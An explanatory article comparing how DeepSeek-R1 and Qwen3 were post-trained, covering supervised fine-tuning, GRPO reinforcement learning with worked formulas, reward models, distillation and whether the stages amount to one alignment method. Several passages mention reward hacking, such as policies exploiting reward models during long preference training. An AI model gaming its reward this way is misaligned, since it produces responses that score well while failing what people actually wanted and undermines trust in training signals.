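# Multi-stage training of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3: one alignment method or several?

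## What post-training is and what the question asks

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining. It turns a program that continues text into an assistant that people can use. In a reasoning model, post-training also teaches the model to write a long chain of thought, meaning intermediate working in ordinary text, before its final answer. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Qwen3, from Alibaba, are two reasoning models whose makers published how they trained them. Both companies alternated between supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce chosen example responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own responses and those that score well become more likely. The early reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code and similar tasks where a rule can check the answer, and a later round added general helpfulness,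 instruction following and safety.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) presents all four of its post-training stages as a single "multi-stage post-training approach" for aligning the model with human preferences and downstream uses. Yet two of those stages teach long chains of thought and train the model on mathematics and coding, where the right answer does not depend on anyone's preferences. The pipeline could be one alignment method carried out in steps, or several methods in a row, of which only the last has much to do with alignment. The distinction matters in practice. If the stages are separable, a developer who dislikes a model's safety behaviour can redo only the last one, but if they are not, changing one stage may undo work done in another.

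DeepSeek described R1 in a preprint in January 2025, and Qwen3's report followed in May. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), on 17 September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is probably the first major large language model to pass peer review, and the referees' comments led the team to clarify technical details such as the kinds of training data and the model's safety. Newer models have overtaken both R1 and Qwen3, but the two still matter because their developers documented the training stages. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls R1 the clearest documentation of a reasoning model's recipe and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models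 mirror it.

### What pretraining leaves undone

A pretrained model, also called a base model, has learned one task: given a stretch of text, predict what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

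a quantity that is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that in fact came next. The Qwen Team ran this procedure over about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. A model that does well at it has picked up a great deal of grammar, fact and technique, but nothing in the procedure asks it to answer anybody.

Lambert shows the gap by comparing two models of the same size, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1. Both models complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush. Tülu 3 then adds his dates in office and stops, while the base model continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes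 this problem to the base model's training objective, which it calls "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Lambert puts R1's reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Reinforcement learning has since taken up a growing share of the computing used to train leading models.

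### The tools of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss function as pretraining, but trains on pairs of a prompt and a good response. The loss usually counts only the response tokens, so the model learns to answer queries rather than write them. For example, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about Germany and Italy, but after SFT it answers that the capital is Paris.

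Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score responses, not example responses. The *policy*, which chooses actions, is the language model itself, viewed as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. An action is usually a whole response, and its reward is a single number. Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 many times, sometimes reaching 408 and sometimes 398. If only 408 earns a reward, RL makes the token sequences that led to 408 more probable and those that led to 398 less probable. SFT gives the model only responses to imitate, so it has no equivalent way to train the model away from wrong ones.

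The score can come from a trained model or from a rule. A *reward model* is a second trained model that scores responses for qualities no rule can check. For example, it might rate a warm, practical reply to someone nervous about a presentation above a curt one, because people preferred similar replies in its training data. A *verifiable reward* comes from a rule, such as matching a known answer or passing a set of tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* describes R1's reward for mathematics and code problems as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. It contrasts this with rewards for matching readers' preferences, which are subjective and so make a poorer target.

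*Rejection sampling* uses a score without any RL. The model generates several responses, a check discards the bad ones, and the developers run SFT on the rest. For example, if four of sixteen attempts at a geometry problem reach the right answer, those four become training examples. The loss function is that of supervised fine-tuning, but the method resembles RL because the model learns from its own better attempts. The boundary between SFT and RL is therefore not sharp, and Lambert lists rejection sampling as the most basic technique of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

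*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The Qwen Team made its smaller Qwen3 models this way, with the larger ones as teachers, and reported that distillation beat RL on performance and training efficiency.

Training data also differs by source. *On-policy* data comes from the model being trained, in its current state; *off-policy* data comes from anywhere else, such as a human writer, another model or an old checkpoint (a saved copy from earlier in training). A student model that trains on its teacher's finished solutions learns off-policy. It learns on-policy if it writes its own solutions and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given each token. Lambert points out that many researchers use the term "on-policy" more loosely, for data that came from the same edition of a model, for instance from the checkpoint that existed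 just before preference training began.

### The InstructGPT recipe

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3, set the template for later pipelines. In January 2022, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that these models had become the default on OpenAI's API. Ouyang and colleagues made them in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers.

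The labelers first wrote demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, for prompts that customers had submitted or labelers had made up. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

For the next step the labelers ranked responses. On some 33,000 prompts they put between four and nine responses in order of preference, and each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine responses give 36). From the pairs the team trained a reward model $r$, which outputs one number for a prompt and response. The training treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which response a labeler would choose:

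$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores predict an even chance that the labeler picks either response, and a lead of 2 predicts about an 88% chance that the labeler picks the higher-scoring one. Only the difference between scores matters, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the predictions. The labelers' choices are also noisy, as they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

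In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updated the model to raise its expected score. This step used no human labels. The team subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence between the policy (the model being trained) and the SFT model it started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score high but aren't what the labelers wanted. Training from demonstrations and rankings in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

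The effect on labeler preference, the team's main measure, was large. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate. SFT alone beat a carefully prompted GPT-3, and PPO improved on SFT. Other results were mixed. InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that supplied all the facts needed (21% against 41%), and it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. PPO also made the model worse at some standard language benchmarks. The team called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing pretraining updates into the PPO training.

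R1 and Qwen3 keep the parts of this recipe but rearrange them. Their SFT examples include long chains of thought, and much of the training signal that came only from the reward model now comes from verifiable rewards. Both also go through a large round of SFT after RL as well as before it. DeepSeek also replaced PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt.

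### What "alignment" can mean here

Ouyang and colleagues say they want models to act as users intend, but they mostly measure whether labelers like the result. They also want the model to avoid causing harm. These are three different things, and a training stage can serve one while ignoring the others.

*Doing what the user asks* means following explicit instructions and unstated ones, such as not making things up. *Matching human preferences* means producing the responses that some group of people rates highest. The two differ because the raters are usually not the users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted. They also acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

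*Avoiding harm* can conflict with both helpfulness and truthfulness, most plainly when the user wants something dangerous. InstructGPT's developers told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Harm was also the hardest of the three to measure. The developers at first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph is harmful in a chatbot but useful to someone training a toxicity filter. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class.

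Verifiable rewards fit this scheme only partly. A person who asks for the value of an integral wants the correct value, so a reward for correctness serves that request. But the reward contains no information about tone, style, or whether a question should be answered at all. Someone who equates alignment with harm avoidance could reasonably deny that RL on mathematics is an alignment method.

### Three tests of whether several stages are one method

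*Do the stages optimize the same objective?* The objective is the function that training maximizes or minimizes, and one can read it from the published loss. By this test, InstructGPT combines several methods, because SFT raises the probability of the demonstrations, reward-model training lowers the error in predicting rankings, and PPO raises a score minus a penalty.

*Are they judged by the same standard of success?* The standard is whatever the developers use to decide that a stage has worked, and it can differ from the stage's training objective. InstructGPT is an unusually clear example. Its SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, meaning that their loss on held-out demonstrations got worse. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for sixteen passes because the extra passes improved both reward-model scores and human preference ratings, and they chose the final SFT checkpoint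 by its reward-model score. The SFT stage therefore shared a standard with the RL stage, which makes the recipe look much more like one method by this test. The standard was not perfectly constant, however, because the labelers' instructions changed between training and final evaluation.

*Does each stage depend on the others?* InstructGPT's stages are closely linked. The reward model starts from the SFT model's parameters, and most of the responses that labelers ranked came from SFT models. PPO also starts from the SFT model, penalizes moving away from it, and uses the reward model to initialize its estimate of expected reward. These links show how OpenAI built the model, but not whether a later stage would fail without the earlier ones. Testing that requires removing a stage or changing the order and measuring the effect.

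## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained

DeepSeek made two reasoning models from one base model. It trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. It then used R1-Zero's outputs to begin training the second, R1, which went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, each followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI described this sequence in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025 and later added appendices on the data, settings and cost.

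R1-Zero and R1 both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 is the assistant that the company had already made from that base by SFT and RL. The company used it to help prepare and judge R1's training data.

The base model had probably been pretrained on a good deal of written reasoning before R1's training began. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the pretraining text came from web pages and e-books, included much mathematics and code, and contained some pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies adding such answers on purpose. It says the mathematics and code enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones.

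### R1-Zero

R1-Zero tested whether a model can learn long reasoning from a score alone, with no examples to copy. DeepSeek put each question into a fixed template with instructions to write the reasoning first and then the answer, each between its own pair of markers. DeepSeek left out any advice on how to reason, such as instructions to reflect or to try a particular strategy, so that it could see what RL produced without such guidance.

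Each response earned the sum of two rewards, both of them computed by rules:

$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

The accuracy reward is the verifiable reward for correct answers and working code, and the format reward is for putting the reasoning between its markers.

DeepSeek-AI lists four kinds of reasoning problem in its RL data: about 26,000 mathematics questions, 25,000 coding tasks (17,000 programming-competition problems and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks), 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek needed answers that a rule could check, so it excluded problems such as mathematical proofs, which a program cannot easily verify. It also used no reward model for R1-Zero because it found that large-scale RL tends to exploit one, and that retraining the reward model in response takes computing power and complicates the pipeline.

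Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to above 70%. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not score length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. These counts show that the model wrote more of the kind of text people write when they recheck their work, but not how often the rechecking changed an answer.

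R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages within a solution. DeepSeek suspects the switching comes from the base model's pretraining text, which was mostly Chinese and English. The reward depended only on the final answer and the markers, so training did not discourage the switching.

### GRPO and one worked group

GRPO is the algorithm that turns these scores into changes in the model. For a question $x$, the model in its current state, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse a response did than the rest of its group:

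$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and all 16 have the right format. The format reward is then the same for every response and cancels out, so a correct response counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) divides by $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The four positive advantages and twelve negative ones sum to zero.

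A correct response gets a larger advantage on a harder question. If only 1 of the 16 responses were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87 and each of the others would get −0.26. If 15 were correct, the single wrong response would get −3.87. If all 16 were correct or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero, and Wang and colleagues point out that the model then learns nothing from the question.

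The advantages enter an objective that training maximizes, averaged over questions and groups:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the probability of a response under the model being updated, $\pi_\theta$, with its probability under the model that generated it. Raising $\rho_i A_i$ makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The ratio is 1 at the first update. But DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them across 16 successive updates of 512 each, so by the later updates the model differed from the one that generated the responses.

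The clip function limits how much a single batch of responses can change the model. Once a good response has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as it was, making it more probable no longer increases the objective. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, a very loose limit, for R1's first RL stage because a tight one would have removed the learning signal from many tokens.

DeepSeek-AI writes the ratio for a whole response, while Wang and colleagues write it for each token and average over the response's length. In both versions, all tokens in a response have the same advantage. So if a correct solution contains a false start that the model later corrects, the update makes both the false start and the correction more probable.

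The last term, $D_i$, is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - 1.$$

The penalty is zero when the model and the reference give a response the same probability and positive otherwise, so it discourages the model from moving away from the reference. InstructGPT used its SFT model as the reference throughout. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, since a good reasoning model may have to move a long way from its starting point over thousands of steps. Because the penalty's weight $\beta$ is only 0.001 and the reference is regularly updated, the penalty slows changes in the model without keeping it close to the base model's behaviour.

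DeepSeek chose GRPO over PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, mainly to save computing. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict from a partial response how much reward the finished one will receive. This is especially hard for long reasoning, where the model may later retract what it wrote. GRPO drops the second network and compares each response's reward with the group average. In a test on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close to it after tuning. The test supports choosing GRPO because it needs less computing and tuning, but gives little reason to think that PPO would have produced a much weaker model.

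### The cold start

DeepSeek trained R1 to produce reasoning like R1-Zero's in a readable form. The four training stages differ in their starting weights, their training text and how that text is scored or selected.

| Stage | Starting weights | Training text | How responses earn their place or their reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start (SFT) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Thousands of R1-Zero solutions, rewritten | Correct answer, readable format |
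| Reasoning RL | Cold-start model | The model's own solutions | Rules for accuracy, format and language |
| Second SFT | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 804,745 samples, most of them from the reasoning RL model | Correct answer, readable reasoning; separate checks for general samples |
| Second RL | Second SFT model | The model's own responses, to reasoning and later also general prompts | The same rules, with two reward models in the last 400 steps |

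The cold start is a small round of SFT on long chains of thought. DeepSeek-AI gathered thousands of reasoning prompts, had R1-Zero write several solutions to each, and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. Software checked the mathematical answers, and rules filtered out repetitive or mixed-language text. DeepSeek-AI then prompted DeepSeek-V3 to tidy the remaining text, including by translating the reasoning into the language of the question. R1-Zero had usually given only the final answer after its reasoning, so DeepSeek-V3 also had to write a clear solution there.

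Annotators set the style of the reasoning by rewriting some of it in a more natural, conversational way. A language model then imitated their versions to rewrite more, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek wanted first-person reasoning that starts with understanding the problem, then moves on to reflection and verification. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I".

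DeepSeek says that it mainly wanted to make a better product, and warns that the style may lead users to trust the model too much. It attributes the vivid reasoning to its own engineering rather than to any human-like intelligence in the model. This is a useful caution for anyone who treats R1's chain of thought as evidence about the model, because the voice in which R1 rechecks itself came from annotators and their imitators, even though the habit of rechecking grew during R1-Zero's RL.

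DeepSeek collected 5,151 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Neither site publishes its tests, so DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek discarded the tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected from the rest those that exposed known wrong solutions.

DeepSeek reports using "thousands" of cold-start samples, while Lambert puts the number at more than 100,000. The samples were strictly off-policy, because R1-Zero wrote them and other models and people edited them, but they were used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base. Lambert nonetheless calls them on-policy.

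### Reasoning RL

The second stage repeated R1-Zero's training from a better starting point. DeepSeek-AI again used GRPO on mathematics, code, science and logic questions, sampling 16 responses per question and replacing the reference model every 400 steps. Training continued until performance on reasoning tasks stopped improving.

Mixed languages returned even after the cold start, particularly where the prompts themselves came in several languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one:

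$$R_{\text{stage 2}} = R_{\text{rule}} + R_{\text{language}}, \qquad R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}.$$

If a chain of thought answering an English question contains 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones, it earns a language reward of 0.9. This reward is fairly strong because it is added to the others without weighting. A correct response with no words in the target language would score the same as a wrong response written entirely in it, provided that both had the right format. In practice, most responses have similar language scores, and their total rewards differ mainly because of correctness.

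DeepSeek accepted a slight loss of performance in exchange for reasoning that people prefer to read. The stage that trains R1 on verifiable problems therefore already includes a reward term meant to satisfy readers rather than to improve correctness. A rule computes this term, without a reward model.

### The second round of supervised fine-tuning

Once reasoning RL had converged, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate training data through rejection sampling, keeping only correct solutions. The data could now include problems that simple rules can't grade. For these, DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the model's answer was correct, given the question and a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

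This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. About 200,000 others covered writing, factual questions, translation, role-play, questions about the model itself and some software engineering. DeepSeek reused part of DeepSeek-V3's SFT data for these. For some tasks, it prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer, and annotators checked the results. Simple messages such as "hello" got no chain of thought, so that the model would learn to answer them directly.

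DeepSeek-AI gives an exact count by subject:

| Subject | Samples | Average tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

General samples make up 22% of the samples but, because they are much shorter, only about 6% of the roughly 4.3 billion tokens. Mathematics and code account for more than 90% of the tokens, so most of the text is still worked solutions, even though this stage introduces writing and conversation. Nearly all the samples consist of one question and one reply, which DeepSeek concedes may limit R1 in longer conversations.

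Both rounds of SFT used ordinary settings. Each ran for two or three passes over its data, with 128 samples per update, and the learning rate fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

### The second round of reinforcement learning

The last stage is the one that DeepSeek describes as aligning the model with human preferences. It also continued to train reasoning. Its reward has three parts:

$$R_{\text{stage 4}} = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}},$$

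$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{rule}}, \qquad R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

The first part applies to problems with checkable answers and the second to everything else. Of the general prompts, 66,000 concern helpfulness and 12,000 harmlessness, and each kind has its own reward model.

DeepSeek-AI trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, each labelled with the better response. It used DeepSeek-V3 to choose the better response, whereas InstructGPT's developers had used people. The prompt instructed DeepSeek-V3 to write its own answer first, then compare the two responses for correctness, helpfulness, relevance and conciseness, and finally choose one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. DeepSeek-V3 judged every pair four times with the order of the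 responses shuffled, and DeepSeek-AI kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The "human preferences" in this reward are therefore DeepSeek-V3's judgements, based on criteria that people wrote.

DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines. The model scores each response individually rather than comparing two. The two reward models also score different parts of a response, which affects whether this stage aligns R1's reasoning or only its answers.

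GRPO needed no change to handle the reward model's scores, because it standardizes rewards within each group and so works with scores on any scale. It applies the same formula to sixteen poems rated between 2 and 5 as to sixteen solutions marked 0 or 1.

The final RL stage lasted 1,700 steps. The first 1,300 continued the reasoning RL, and DeepSeek used general prompts and reward models only in the last 400. It kept this preference training short because longer runs led to reward hacking. The part of R1's reinforcement learning that resembles RLHF therefore took up less than a quarter of the final stage, and less than 4% of the number of steps in R1-Zero's run.

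### The cost

DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which cost $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero, whose outputs supplied the cold start, took 101,000 of those hours, more than two thirds of the total, on 512 chips for about 198 hours. R1 itself took 41,000, on the same chips for about 80 hours, and the SFT data took the other 5,000.

The total excludes the base model, which Scientific American reports cost about $6 million. It also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model with a different type of chip, and DeepSeek's table has no line for annotators or failed approaches. The total is therefore what the successful training runs would cost someone who already had the base model and knew what to do.

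### Which stages pass on weights and which pass on data

Wang and colleagues describe each stage of R1's training as continuing from the model that the previous stage produced, with the second SFT applied to the model from reasoning RL. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, say instead that the second SFT started afresh from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

Marjanović and colleagues are right that DeepSeek-AI went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base after reasoning RL. DeepSeek-AI wrote twice in the January text that it trained this base model on the new data, a set of 800,000 samples. Appendix B.4.2, which covers the SFT settings, lists the same base model for both rounds. DeepSeek-AI kept solutions from the model trained with reasoning RL but did not continue training from its weights.

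The stages alternate between passing on text and passing on weights. R1-Zero generated text for the cold start. Reasoning RL started from the cold-start weights and generated text for the second SFT. The final RL stage then started from the weights that the second SFT produced. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, describes R1's recipe as a loop in which each stage collects material for the next, and calls it the same pipeline "rolled twice". That fits, except that the second pass starts again from the base model.

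After pretraining, the weights of the released R1 went through one round of SFT and 1,700 steps of RL. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps and the entire reasoning RL stage influenced those weights only through generated text that was used in later training. The second SFT is in effect distillation, with the reasoning RL model as the teacher and the base model it was trained from as the student. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 samples, and it called that distillation.

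The samples pass on much of what the first model learned, since they include hundreds of thousands of complete solutions with their false starts and corrections. However, they contain only right answers, so the base model does not see the wrong answers that RL had taught the first model to avoid. It also could not directly learn habits that the filters removed, such as switching languages. It did learn the first-person style, because the cold-start model had learned that style, kept it through RL and used it in the samples.

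R1 also inherited behavior from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to edit the cold-start solutions, grade answers that rules could not check, supply much of the general data and choose the preferred responses for the helpfulness model. DeepSeek had already post-trained V3 as an assistant, so some of this behavior comes from an earlier round of alignment outside the four stages. A developer who repeated those stages with a different helper model would probably get a different assistant, even with the same base model and rewards.

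## How Qwen3 was trained

Alibaba's Qwen Team trained its largest Qwen3 models in the same order as R1, with a cold start, reasoning RL, a second round of SFT and a final round of RL. But each stage continued from the previous stage's weights, with no return to the base model. The third stage also had a different purpose, which was to teach the model to answer directly (non-thinking mode) as well as after a long chain of thought (thinking mode). Users previously had to switch between two models, such as the chat model Qwen2.5 and the reasoning model QwQ.

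The *Qwen3 Technical Report* covers eight models. Six, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, use all their parameters for every token. The other two use only a fraction. Qwen3-235B-A22B activates 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B activates 3 billion of its 30 billion. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B went through the four stages. The remaining six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, learned from those two by distillation.

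Like R1's base model, the Qwen3 base models had probably been trained on plenty of step-by-step reasoning before post-training began. In the second of three pretraining phases, which covered about 5 trillion tokens, the Qwen Team raised the share of science, engineering, code, reasoning and synthetic text. Earlier Qwen models, including versions specialized in mathematics and programming, generated the synthetic text.

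### The cold start

The Qwen Team gathered problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of tests. The team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an earlier chat model, to remove problems that are hard to verify, such as questions with several parts or requests for general writing. It also removed problems the model could answer correctly without a chain of thought, so that the remaining ones would require reasoning rather than a lucky guess. The same model labelled each problem by subject, which helped the team keep the subjects balanced.

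QwQ-32B, Alibaba's strongest reasoning model at the time, then wrote several responses to each problem. Where it kept failing, human annotators judged the accuracy of its responses by hand. For problems that it solved at least once, the team discarded responses with

- a wrong final answer,
- a lot of repetition,
- clear guesswork in place of reasoning,
- a mismatch between the reasoning and the final summary,
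- an inappropriate mix of languages or shift in style, or
- a suspicious similarity to the problems held back for validation.

The fourth filter affects how much one can trust the finished model's chain of thought. A model that imitates responses whose summaries don't match their reasoning could learn to give answers that don't follow from its own reasoning.

The team trained on only a selected part of the remaining data, and it recommends using as few samples and training steps as possible. It wanted the model to learn basic reasoning patterns at this stage and make most of its improvement during RL, because too much imitation could limit what the model later discovers. This makes sense with GRPO, because a model trained for long on QwQ-32B's solutions might write responses too similar for GRPO to learn much from comparing them. But the team gives no sample count and no comparison with a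 larger cold start, so its advice is based on judgement rather than a published result.

### Reasoning RL

For the second stage, the Qwen Team collected 3,995 query-verifier pairs, each consisting of a problem and a way to check its answer. DeepSeek's RL data for R1 contained about 88,000 problems. The Qwen Team chose its problems by four criteria: the cold start had not used them, the cold-start model could learn from them, they were as hard as possible, and together they covered many sub-fields. The second criterion limits how hard the problems can be, because under GRPO the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

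The team found that large batches and many responses per problem helped, as did some off-policy training, which gets more learning out of each response that the model has generated. It also controlled the model's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v).$$

If two continuations each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and the model will almost always write the same thing. RL tends to lower entropy because it makes whatever already works more probable. The team held entropy steady or let it rise slowly so that the model would keep trying different solutions.

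The 235B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps, in a single run during which the team adjusted no settings by hand. The score is an average over 64 attempts at each of the exam's 30 problems, so the model went from solving about 21 problems on average to about 25.5.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, but the lengths of the two runs aren't directly comparable because the Qwen Team does not give its batch size. The starting points differ more clearly, since Qwen3 began RL at roughly the level that R1-Zero reached through RL. Pretraining and the cold start had therefore supplied most of Qwen3's final score, but without an AIME score for the base model, we can't tell how much each contributed.

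### Thinking mode fusion

The third stage is another round of SFT, starting from the model trained with reasoning RL. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes two kinds of training data, one for each mode.

The model itself generated the thinking examples. To protect its reasoning ability from the new training, the team gave it the cold-start problems again and kept its good responses by rejection sampling. Training a model on text it was already likely to write changes its parameters little, so these examples preserve the old behaviour while the others add a new one. Qwen3's samples only had to preserve reasoning that the model already had, whereas those in R1's second SFT had to teach reasoning to the base model.

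The non-thinking examples covered coding, mathematics, instruction following, creative writing, question answering, role-play and tasks in many languages. The team assessed their quality with automatically generated checklists and included extra translation tasks to help with languages that have little training text.

Users choose the mode by adding a flag, /think or /no_think, to a message or to the system instructions. Thinking is the default, so the team left the flag out of some thinking examples. It also built longer conversations with several flags, in which the model has to follow the most recent one, even if later messages have no flag. A non-thinking response begins with an empty thinking block. This keeps the format the same in both modes, and a developer can force a direct answer by inserting the empty block before the model starts to write.

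Qwen3 also has a *thinking budget*, which the team never trained directly. The user sets a maximum number of thinking tokens. If the model reaches the limit, software stops the thinking and inserts an instruction to answer now because time is short. The model then answers from its unfinished reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies this type of intervention as a way of allocating computing at inference time, when the model's weights no longer change.

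According to the Qwen Team, the ability to answer from unfinished reasoning emerged from the fusion stage, because a model that has learned to answer after full reasoning and after none can also handle the cases in between. As evidence, the team reports that the 235B model's scores rise smoothly with the thinking budget on four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. This shows that the budget works in the finished model, but to show that fusion is the cause, the team would also need the same curves for the model before fusion.

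### General RL

The last stage trains the model on more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The Qwen Team groups them under five abilities:

- following instructions about content, length and structure,
- keeping to the required format,
- being helpful, engaging and natural in style on open-ended requests,
- using tools, and
- specialized uses such as answering from retrieved documents without making things up.

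Format training included the mode flags because the model still sometimes used the wrong mode after the fusion stage. For tool use, the model was trained on whole multi-turn interactions in which a real environment returned the results of its actions.

The team used three kinds of reward for these tasks. The first is a rule, as in reasoning RL, and it works for instructions such as "use exactly three bullet points". The second is a score from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which reads the response alongside a reference answer. This avoids penalizing correct answers in an unexpected form. For example, if the reference is "8 May 1945", a rule requiring an exact match would reject "the eighth of May, 1945", but a language model can recognize it as correct. The third is a score from a reward model that the team trained on human preference data, and it is used for requests that have no reference answer.

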